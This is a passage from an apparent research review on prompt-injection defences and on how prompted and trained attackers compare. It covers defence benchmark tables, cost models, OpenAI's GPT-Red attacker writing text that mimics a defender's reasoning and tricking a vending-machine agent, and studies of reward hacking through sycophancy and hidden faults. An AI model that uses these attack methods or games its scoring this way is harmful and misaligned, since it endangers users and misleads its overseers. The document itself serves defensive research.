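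| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
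| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Two defences that work by prompting alone, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, gave Gemini no meaningful protection. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The third prompt-based defence, the optimised string of Zhou, Li and Wang, was tested on jailbreaks from HarmBench. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack 96%.

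Nasr and colleagues conclude that the AgentDojo prompts add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget to break that model too. The result comes from only one search per scenario, and they believe separate searches vary a lot.

Defences that update the model's weights did no better. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on HarmBench. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, allowed 5% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The attacker needed a median of 37 queries to first succeed against it, compared with 14 against the ordinary model, so the training only slowed the attacker.

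Nasr and colleagues' explanation is that these models were trained on fixed or weak attacks, whereas robust image classifiers were trained on attacks optimised during training. DataSentinel fits this explanation poorly, because its training alternated between attack and defence. A trained attacker still redirected the target to the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence.

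None of the 12 defences has rules that a model rewrote based on the defence's own failures, so these results do not directly test ICAG, AEGIS or SED. SED has at least been tested against attackers that adapted to it, though by its own designers. The results do show that a low success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

An automatic attacker's failure does not prove that a model is safe either. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people together beat all 29 scenarios that the automatic search also attempted, while the search beat 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Among individuals who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded on 75%.

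The judge in the final test should differ from the one that guided the rounds, because attackers learn to exploit the rule that scores them. While attacking StruQ, one trained attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, although this showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The test should also include harmless requests, run against the same frozen version of the defence. On Gemini, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. If the defence keeps learning after release, the operator needs to repeat the whole test on the updated version.

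### A checklist for published claims

These questions are in rough order of importance.

1. **Who attacked the finished defence?** Look for an attacker from outside the rounds that knew the defence and could revise its attacks. Check how many queries it had and whether its success rate was still rising when they ran out.
2. **Who judged the attacks?** If the judge also guided the search, look for a second judge or human labels on a sample of the accepted attacks.
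3. **What happened to harmless requests?** The same frozen version should face requests that sound dangerous but are not, with the undefended target as a baseline.
4. **How often did the attack succeed without the defence?** A rate near zero leaves nothing for the defence to improve.
5. **Did the compared methods have equal budgets?** A rate after 5,000 queries and a rate after 20 measure different things.
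6. **Did older attackers face the newest defender?** Results for the latest pair alone cannot rule out cycling.
7. **How many different attacks succeeded?** A thousand successes with one opening may amount to a single weakness.
8. **What does the final prompt contain?** Task names, file paths or phrases from individual attacks suggest that it has memorised its training cases.
9. **Did each repeated run start afresh?** Stored strategies or memories make later results depend on earlier ones.
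10. **Can the operator trace and remove a bad rule?** For a defence with memory, look for a test that deletes an entry, resumes learning and checks whether the problem returns.

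## Cost and speed compared with fine-tuned adversarial training

A fair cost comparison between prompting and training has to include finding the improvement, deploying it, using it on each request, and repeating the work when the target model changes. Elapsed time needs to be measured separately, because the cost of a run doesn't reliably indicate how long it takes.

### The price of a prompted search

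Most model calls in a prompted search go to scoring candidates. For a two-sided search like AEGIS, the total is

$$C = 2\,R\,S\,K\,(mE+w)$$

where *R* is the number of outer iterations, *S* the inner steps in each side's turn, and *K* the candidate prompts per step. Scoring a candidate takes *m* calls on each of *E* examples, and writing it takes *w* calls.

AEGIS sets both *R* and *S* to 8, which gives at most 128 steps. Liu, Hsu and colleagues do not report how many candidates they scored per step. If we assume four candidates per step and one call per candidate for each of the 40 training essays, scoring takes at most 128 × 4 × 40 = 20,480 calls.

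The actual number of calls was probably higher. Scoring an attack requires both a detection verdict and a mark, and scoring a detection prompt requires both injected and clean essays, so *m* is closer to 2. With one more call for the criticism and one for the rewrite, the total is 41,984.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If each call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100, the 20,480 scoring calls cost $31 and the fuller count of calls costs $63. The scoring calls alone would cost $3 on GPT-6 Luna and $307 on GPT-6 Astra. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more, because it writes more output tokens, which are priced higher than input tokens.

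### The price of training

Published accounts of fine-tuning attackers and defenders against each other rarely report the total time and expense. *Learning to Attack and Defend* lists the hardware and number of steps for its method, AdvGRPO, but not the elapsed time or the fees for the judge.

AdvGRPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to the same request and trains the model to make those scoring above the group's average more likely. AdvGRPO first trains an attacker alone for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. It then trains the attacker and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender for up to 500 steps, alternating between them every ten steps. Both stages ran on one machine with four A100 GPUs. To save memory, AdvGRPO trains small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

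Training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the success rate of attacks on the defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. The defender still answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 95.6% before training.

GPT-4.1 judged every attempt. The judge scores the attacker's prompt and the target's reply separately on attacker steps, and only the reply on defender steps. If each step covers four goals with eight attempts each, which is one reading of the published settings, the full 700 steps need about 36,800 judge calls, more than the 20,480 scoring calls in the AEGIS example. With the same token counts and prices as in that example, the judge calls would cost about $55.

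Results also vary between runs. Across three runs of a shorter, 300-step version, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. An operator who trains several defenders and keeps the best one has to pay to train all of them.

Simpler fine-tuning methods can cost less than a prompted search. At OpenAI's November prices, training GPT-4.1 mini cost $5 per million tokens, so three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $7.50, plus the cost of producing the examples. MART trained its defender in roughly this way, on selected safe answers. Reinforcement learning costs more. At OpenAI's August 2026 prices, training o4-mini with it cost $100 per hour.

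New customers can no longer buy either service. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum, existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. For an operator who uses OpenAI's newest models, the practical alternative to prompting is to train a different, open-weight model.

### An $18 run and a $10,000 run

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest cost advantages for prompting. Like GRPO, the method samples groups of answers, but it leaves the weights fixed. A model compares the good and bad answers in each group, writes down why some succeeded, and adds, edits or deletes entries in a list of lessons. The list then goes into the prompt.

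The learning run used 100 maths problems, with five attempts at each in three passes. It took six hours and cost about $18. For comparison, Cai and colleagues reproduced ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems using code. That took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at $0.50 per GPU-hour. The table shows average scores on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

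| Model | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with ReTool's training | about $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with written lessons | about $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | none | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with written lessons | about $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |

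The headline result compares the last row with ReTool. This is unfair because DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and already beat ReTool by 13 points on the 2024 problems without any lessons. The lessons added only 2.7 points to that lead.

The two smaller models make a better comparison because they started from similar scores. On the 2024 problems, training added 37 points for $10,000, while written lessons added four points for $4. The lessons cost far less per point, but nothing in the results suggests that spending more on them would add 37 points.

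The experiments tested maths and web search, not defence. Maths problems have known answers, but a defender usually has to rely on a fallible judge. When Cai and colleagues withheld the correct answers during learning, DeepSeek's gain fell from 2.7 points to 0.7 on the 2024 problems and from 5.4 to 1.0 on the 2025 problems. A prompted defender with an unreliable judge might similarly lose much of its benefit.

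The $18 cost also reflects DeepSeek's low prices. The run used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, which would cost up to $710 on GPT-6 Astra. The $10,000 figure is about 14 times that amount, compared with more than 500 times the DeepSeek cost.

### Deploying the result

An operator can deploy or undo a new system prompt by replacing text, whereas a newly trained model also needs hardware to run on. Cai and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuned model ReTool can solve about 400 problems an hour on four rented GPUs that cost $2 an hour in total, or half a cent per problem. DeepSeek's model with the lessons in its prompt costs about two cents per problem.

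By these figures, ReTool recovers its training cost after about 665,000 problems, or 69 days with all four GPUs fully occupied. But the half-cent price holds only at full occupancy. Below 100 problems an hour, renting the GPUs costs more than two cents per problem, so ReTool never recovers its training cost.

The prompted method's cost includes the expense of running a larger model, just as its accuracy includes any benefit from that model. Most of the extra one and a half cents comes from the larger model rather than the lessons. The lessons may even reduce running costs, because the model made fewer tool calls after learning them.

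Weight updates can also harm abilities outside the training task, so deployment requires broader testing. ReTool scored 18.3% on a web-search benchmark, while the model it started from scored 31.9%. AdvGRPO's defenders, however, stayed within 0.2 points of the original model on MMLU, the set of exam questions. A new prompt also needs testing before deployment.

### Paying on every request

If a trained defence and a prompted one work equally well on the same model, training becomes cheaper after

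$$N=\frac{T-P}{t\,p}$$

requests. Here *T* is the cost of training, *P* the cost of the prompt search, *t* the number of extra tokens the prompted defence adds to each request, and *p* the price per token.

Prompt caching can change *p* by a factor of ten or more. The provider stores its processed version of the beginning of a prompt and charges less for that part when later requests begin with exactly the same text. A fixed system prompt is well suited to this.

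In the table, *T* is $10,000, *P* is $31 and *t* is 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words of rules. The other prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The DeepSeek figures are off-peak prices from September 2026.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | Break-even requests, no caching | Break-even requests, with caching |
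|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 1.0 million | 10 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 1.2 million | 50 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 10 million | 200 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.22 | $0.007 | 45 million | 1.4 billion |

For a small service, the extra prompt text costs so little that training would never pay for itself on cost alone. A large service could reach the break-even point in days without caching, but might take years with it.

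The $10,000 figure comes from training a maths model, and training a defence may cost much less. At the GPU price Cai and colleagues used, AdvGRPO's four GPUs would cost $48 a day. Assuming a run takes a week, the GPUs and the estimated judge calls would cost about $390 in total. Every number in the last two columns would fall by a factor of about 28. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices, training would break even at 360,000 requests without caching and 7.2 million with it.

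Caching can also add to the cost. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for 30 minutes, and Anthropic charges the same multiple to store it for five. If requests arrive further apart than that, each is billed at the higher price and caching makes the defence 25% more expensive. Text must also reach a minimum length to be cached. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives this as 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5, while AEGIS's final detection prompt has only about 150. The prompt also comes after the essay, which differs every time, so the cache could not reuse the prompt even if it were longer.

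Retrieval adds fewer tokens to each prompt than including every rule, but those tokens are usually charged at full price because the selected rules change from one request to the next. On GPT-6.1 Terra, 300 retrieved tokens cost six times as much as 1,000 cached ones. Retrieval is cheaper only when the full list of rules is more than 20 times as long as the part it selects. SED's library of 12 policies on HarmBench would therefore cost less as a fixed prompt, while its library of 96 policies for agents might cost about the same either way. Retrieved rules should come after any fixed text, because a change near the beginning of a prompt prevents the cache from reusing what follows.

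An extra model call can cost more than extra rules. On GPT-6.1 Terra, the 100 tokens a guard writes before its verdict cost as much as 10,000 tokens of cached rules, and the guard's reading of the request adds to that cost. Membrane makes two such calls, one for its retrieval critic and one for the guard itself.

AEGIS similarly has a model read each essay a second time. Checking a 1,000-token essay on GPT-6.1 Terra, with a 150-token prompt and 100 tokens of output, costs about $0.00165. Checking six assignments from each of the 1,028 students in the original course would cost about $10. Training the grader to ignore injections could remove that charge, but if the training cost $10,000, the savings would cover it only after about six million essays. A trained detector would save even less, because it would still have to read every essay.

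### Repeating the work for a new model

The break-even number of requests applies separately to each version of the target model. An operator who changes models every six months would need about 55,000 requests a day to reach GPT-6.1 Terra's break-even number of ten million without caching, or 1.1 million a day to reach the higher number with caching. The operator may not be able to keep an old fine-tuned model for longer, since OpenAI runs such models only until it retires the base model.

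A prompted defence may also need another search for a different model, since AEGIS's final prompt missed most attacks on two weaker models. Liu, Hsu and colleagues ran separate contests on other models, which give some idea of what repeating the search would cost. Each cell shows the share of injected essays detected, then the share of clean essays cleared.

| Model | After one outer iteration | After four |
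|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.94 |

Under the earlier assumptions, one outer iteration needs 2,560 scoring calls and costs about $4 on GPT-6.1 Terra. One iteration was enough for Flash-Lite. Three more caught a few more attacks but raised about as many extra false alarms. GPT-5-mini needed three iterations to reach 0.90. Four were not enough for GPT-4.1-nano, so a low price per search doesn't guarantee a usable defence.

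### Elapsed time

The 128 steps of an AEGIS run must run in order because each builds on the previous one, but the 160 scoring calls within a step can run at the same time. If every call takes five seconds, making all 20,480 scoring calls one after another would take 28 hours. If each step takes one call for the criticism, one for the rewrite and one parallel batch for scoring, the whole run would take about half an hour. DeepSeek's limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests on V4-Flash is well above the 160 needed.

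Anthropic offers a 50% discount on requests that can wait for batch processing, but using it would slow the search, which would have to wait at each of its 128 steps. The discount is better suited to the final test, where all the cases are ready at once.

GPU-hours don't measure elapsed time either. ReTool's 20,000 GPU-hours would take 208 days on four GPUs or about eight days on 100, if the work divided perfectly. Reinforcement learning has to finish one step before starting the next, so adding GPUs eventually stops helping.

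Prompting's speed advantage is clearest when a new attack appears. A defender such as SED can turn one failure into a written policy with a few model calls, while a trained defender needs a set of examples and another training run. Both defences need testing before release, so the time saved is a smaller share of the total once testing is included.

A prompted defence can slow down every request. If a detector has to finish before the target model starts, the user waits for two model calls instead of one. Running both at the same time avoids most of the delay, but wastes the target's call whenever the detector finds an attack. Caching a long system prompt makes it faster to process as well as cheaper.

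### Comparisons at equal cost

None of the papers on AEGIS, AdvGRPO and Training-Free GRPO compares prompting with weight updates at equal cost on the same defence task. AEGIS's baselines did not learn from its 40 training essays, so a small classifier trained on the same essays and attacks would be a stronger baseline. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its defender with the original model and two other trained defenders, but not with the original model under an optimised system prompt.

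A fair experiment could start with one open-weight model, such as the Qwen2.5-7B that AdvGRPO defends. One copy would get an evolved prompt and the other trained adapters, using the same starting attacks and judge. Both budgets would include attack generation, judge calls, failed runs and the choice of settings. The experimenters would compare attack success and over-refusal at several spending levels, for example $50, $500 and $5,000 on each side. Several levels are necessary because prompting may perform better at $50 and then stop improving, while training may need $500 to show any benefit. The results should also include the cost per request, since a prompt that performs better at $50 could still be the more expensive defence after ten million requests.

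## Whether a prompted attacker can replace a trained one

On some ordinary tasks, searching for a better prompt has improved a model more than reinforcement learning did, with far fewer attempts. But in the largest published comparison of attackers, trained attackers did better than prompted ones, although the gap is smaller in newer tests.

### The case for prompting

The best results for prompting come from GEPA, the optimiser that filled a prompt with case notes in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), who created it, argue in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning wastes information by reducing each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) to a single score, even though the rollout leaves a written record of reasoning, tool calls and error messages. A model that reads this record may see what went wrong after only a few attempts.

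GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which starts with one simple prompt, and repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. A model reads the record of those attempts, with their scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a separate set of validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

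At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

The results of a prompt search depend heavily on which prompt it chooses to rewrite. A search that always rewrites the current best prompt can get stuck improving one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt scores at least as well on all of them. It then picks one at random to rewrite, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for a beam search like ProTeGi's.

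Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that AdvGRPO builds on. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task for Qwen3 8B | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
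| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, by up to 19 points, and lost by six points on AIME 2025. The paper also reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts, but that figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and led by less than three points. On HotpotQA, where it led by 19 points, its rollout budget was only 3.5 times smaller than GRPO's. Across all six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO.

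GRPO also did surprisingly badly. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so part of GEPA's lead may come from poor GRPO training runs. Agrawal and colleagues trained only small adapters, though they report a similar result from updating all the weights.

These tasks are easier to learn from than a refusal, because the feedback can specify which document was missing or which instruction the model broke. But GEPA can also search for harmful inputs. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA would evolve an instruction that made GPT-5 Mini fail at maths without changing the problems. The resulting instruction contained irrelevant trivia and cut accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the answer format instead of an answer. GEPA found this weakness without any weight updates, but models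 trained to resist attacks are a harder test than GPT-5 Mini, which had no particular training to resist trivia.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further. The attacker mainly does prompt injection. It may alter one tool result, or a few unprivileged files, that another agent will read during a task. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text that its attack will replace or extend.

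GPT-Red writes its drafts as files in a terminal and tests them with a tool called defender_model. The tool inserts the draft, runs the defending agent, and returns a record of the agent's actions, feedback from judges, and often the probabilities the agent assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that produces many variants. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by asking questions that repeatedly narrowed the range of possible values.

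OpenAI trained the attacker by self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. The system chooses a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker tests drafts against the defender and submits one final attack. The drafts themselves earn nothing.
3. Programs and judge models check that the attack changes only what a real adversary could control. An invalid attack earns no reward.
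4. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had used on one defender against the others. Some no longer worked, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

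The defenders also need to keep learning. In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders, and later attackers did better against nearly every defender. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well mainly against those defenders and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

The final run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Early in training, the attacker mostly told defenders to ignore their instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, which the defender treated as conclusions it had already reached. OpenAI's web post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this attack could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but succeeds less than 10% of the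 time on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included attacks from GPT-Red.

### GPT-Red against prompted GPT-5.5

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red, prompted GPT-5.5 and human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better with the defender_model tool, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

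The 71-point gap overstates the effect of training, because prompted GPT-5.5 closed part of it just by testing its attacks. It is fairer to compare GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both have the same testing tool. GPT-Red had a higher success rate after the same number of calls to the defender, and it also tended to make more calls. Training therefore seems to have made each call more useful and the attacker more persistent.

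Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 isolates the effect of training better than most comparisons do, because GPT-Red started with GPT-5.5's weights. Some of the gain could still come from GPT-Red being more willing to write attacks, since its training rewarded it for writing them, while GPT-5.5 has safety training and may hold back when asked.

A test on ten data-theft tasks comes closer to how the prompted attackers in earlier sections work, because both GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 could carry lessons from one attempt to the next and choose which task to attack. The target was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Neither the tasks nor the attack set-up had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Each attacker had three independent runs. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept solving them.

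Ten tasks are too few to measure the gap. But an attacker built from the same model kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 had stalled, so the target still had weaknesses that GPT-5.5 failed to find.

The paper also provides good evidence that in-context adaptation works. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker, an internal model without the usual training to refuse, a fixed number of queries to a defender. The attacker either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It succeeded more often with the same number of queries when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The tests of X-Teaming did not include this comparison.

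GPT-Red's weights are fixed when it attacks, so it also adapts only in context. Training made it better at revising failed attacks, which a prompted attacker already does. In one trial, it targeted an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practising on a simulated copy before attacking the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a product worth over $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The trial did not include prompted GPT-5.5, so it does not show how much of GPT-Red's success required training rather than in-context adaptation alone.

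### Attackers as a source of training data

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to supply attacks for training other models, so Wallace and colleagues also compared attackers for that purpose. In a smaller experiment, separate from the GPT-Red run, they trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen prompted model, the same kind of model with access to the defender, and one that learned through self-play. They tested the defenders on held-out prompt injections in chat. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and became the most robust.

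This is a stronger argument for training than a higher success rate would be, because it measures how much the attacks help the defence. It fits *AgentSafeEvo*'s results with fixed and evolving attackers. However, neither frozen attacker had a growing library of strategies like AutoDAN-Turbo's. An attacker that keeps its lessons between rounds might keep challenging a defender for longer.

### Why prompt search may explore less

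*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) offers a possible reason for the gap. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Finding such a flaw is similar to finding an attack, because the model has to discover behaviour that its designers did not intend.

They built three environments with deliberate flaws:

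- Half of a set of exam questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward on those questions by following the hint.
- Simulated users asked about delusional ideas. The scoring rewarded agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and reasonable answers otherwise.
- The model had to link words through common phrases and list any faults in its answer. The grader read the list too, so the model could score higher by hiding faults.

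GEPA searched for system prompts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, while reinforcement learning trained the same model directly. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the trained model. Training required 20 to 160 times as many model calls as the prompt search.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA may explore less well because it makes a few large edits, while reinforcement learning takes many small steps. A rewritten prompt usually commits the model to a whole strategy, and GEPA discards it unless it scores better than the old prompt on the same small batch, so GEPA can lose a good idea whose first version is poor. Reinforcement learning samples thousands of responses and makes the successful ones slightly more likely, so a behaviour that first appears by chance can become common without anyone describing it.

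The experiment does not test this explanation directly, since it never varies the size of the edits. The best evidence for it comes from adding a teacher, a model that Biddulph and Carroll trained by reinforcement learning. They showed the teacher's responses and rewards to the model that rewrites GEPA's prompts. This, together with an explicit request to look for exploits, significantly raised the final reward in at least one environment. Adding the teacher's private reasoning never helped significantly. If examples of successful behaviour are enough to improve a prompt, then part of the difficulty was finding the behaviour rather than describing it.

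Exploration can't explain the whole gap, because in two environments no prompt fully matched training even with a teacher. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. The models writing the prompts, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, also seemed to avoid proposing exploits until instructed to. A prompted attacker could therefore fall short because it lacks good examples, because its prompt can't hold enough information, or because it avoids proposing attacks, and each problem needs a different remedy.

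Using a teacher also gives up much of the saving, since someone has to train the teacher first. It makes most sense when a trained attacker already exists and the operator wants to understand what it learned. Prompts that made the model exploit the scoring often described the exploit plainly, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of trained models that exploited it just as often. When another model deleted those descriptions from the prompts, the model exploited the scoring less. A red team would benefit from similarly readable prompts, because developers can learn what to fix from a written strategy, whereas a trained attacker gives them only examples.

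### When training cannot start

Reinforcement learning has an exploration problem of its own, which appears when the target is very strong. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker with four billion parameters to write prompt injections. Like GRPO, their method learns only from groups of attacks that contain both successes and failures. If each of *K* attacks on a scenario succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of such a group is

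$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

The attacker learns only from groups of attacks that include at least one success. With eight attacks per group and a 10% success rate, 57% of groups do. At a success rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 does, so the attacker cannot improve.

The remedy is a curriculum that trains the attacker on easier targets first. The table shows how often attackers with different curricula succeeded within ten attempts on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks.

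| Targets during training, in order | Against GPT-5.6 Luna | Against GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The final target only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Starting with an easy target is not enough, because the attacker must already succeed occasionally against each new target. Training against GPT-4o-mini did not make it succeed often enough against Luna to learn. Training had been useless, but the full curriculum made it highly effective. Although training used only the GitHub cases, the attacker beat Terra on 45% of the daily-life cases and 32% of the shopping cases. It also beat GPT-6 Luna, which it had not faced in training, on 47.3% of all cases.

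Without training, the same small model almost never succeeded against any of these targets. This is weaker evidence against prompting than it appears, because the untrained model used one fixed prompt and learned nothing from its failures. A reflective attacker can learn even from attacks that earn no reward. In principle, it could find the first few successes that training needs, so the easier targets would no longer be necessary.

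### Comparisons at equal compute

The most direct recent comparison is *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which tested the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* alongside several prompted ones. AutoPI uses a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. For each scenario, a model writes one injection for every entry. A judge explains why each attempt failed, and the model uses the explanation to write as many as three variants. An alternative strategy skips the catalogue and repeatedly rewrites one existing injection, called the seed.

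Damianakis and Psounis also tested PIMiner. They describe it as trained, but its preparation only builds a library of strategies, so it counts here as a prompted attacker with a memory. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once. IPI Arena is the public release of the competition scenarios that OpenAI used.

| Attacker | Preparation | AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 5.5 | IPI Arena, Qwen3.6-35B |
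|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection | none | 10.4% | 4.1% | not run |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | none | 42.9% | 6.2% | 34.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | none | 68.2% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| PIMiner | strategy library | 57.3% | 5.2% | 39.0% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | weight updates | 84.1% | 5.2% | 36.6% |

On AgentDojo with the Qwen target, the trained attacker clearly beat AutoPI, and its prior training helped more than AutoPI's learning during the test. The trained attacker used 41 attempts per scenario, all written in advance without seeing the target's replies, while AutoPI could make up to 601 and learn from each failure. The trained attacker's first attempt alone succeeded in 42.6% of the scenarios, as often as AutoPI's whole catalogue did after up to 529 attempts.

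The methods score about the same in the other two columns. On IPI Arena, the catalogue strategy broke 14 of the 41 scenarios, the trained attacker 15 and PIMiner 16. PIMiner had built its library on 20 of those scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke ten, PIMiner nine and the trained attacker eight. Against Haiku 5.5, where the budgets were not equal, AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios and the trained attacker five. The fixed injection alone broke four, so the near-tie mostly reflects how little any of these attackers achieved against Haiku. In either column, a difference of one or two scenarios could easily be chance.

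The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because AutoPI's attacker had 35 billion parameters and the trained one had four billion. The larger model did worse on AgentDojo despite its size, which somewhat strengthens the case for training there. PIMiner and AutoPI at least used the same base model.

The equal-compute comparison counts only part of the compute used to train the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that the curriculum took at least 78 GPU-hours on their hardware, and they spread those hours over all the attempts the trained attacker made on both benchmarks, including those beyond its equal-compute budget. By their conversion, AutoPI's whole catalogue run on AgentDojo used about 51 GPU-hours, less than the training alone. The 84.1% therefore describes an attacker that someone has already trained and can reuse. For one assessment of this size, an operator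 without a trained attacker would use less compute by prompting.

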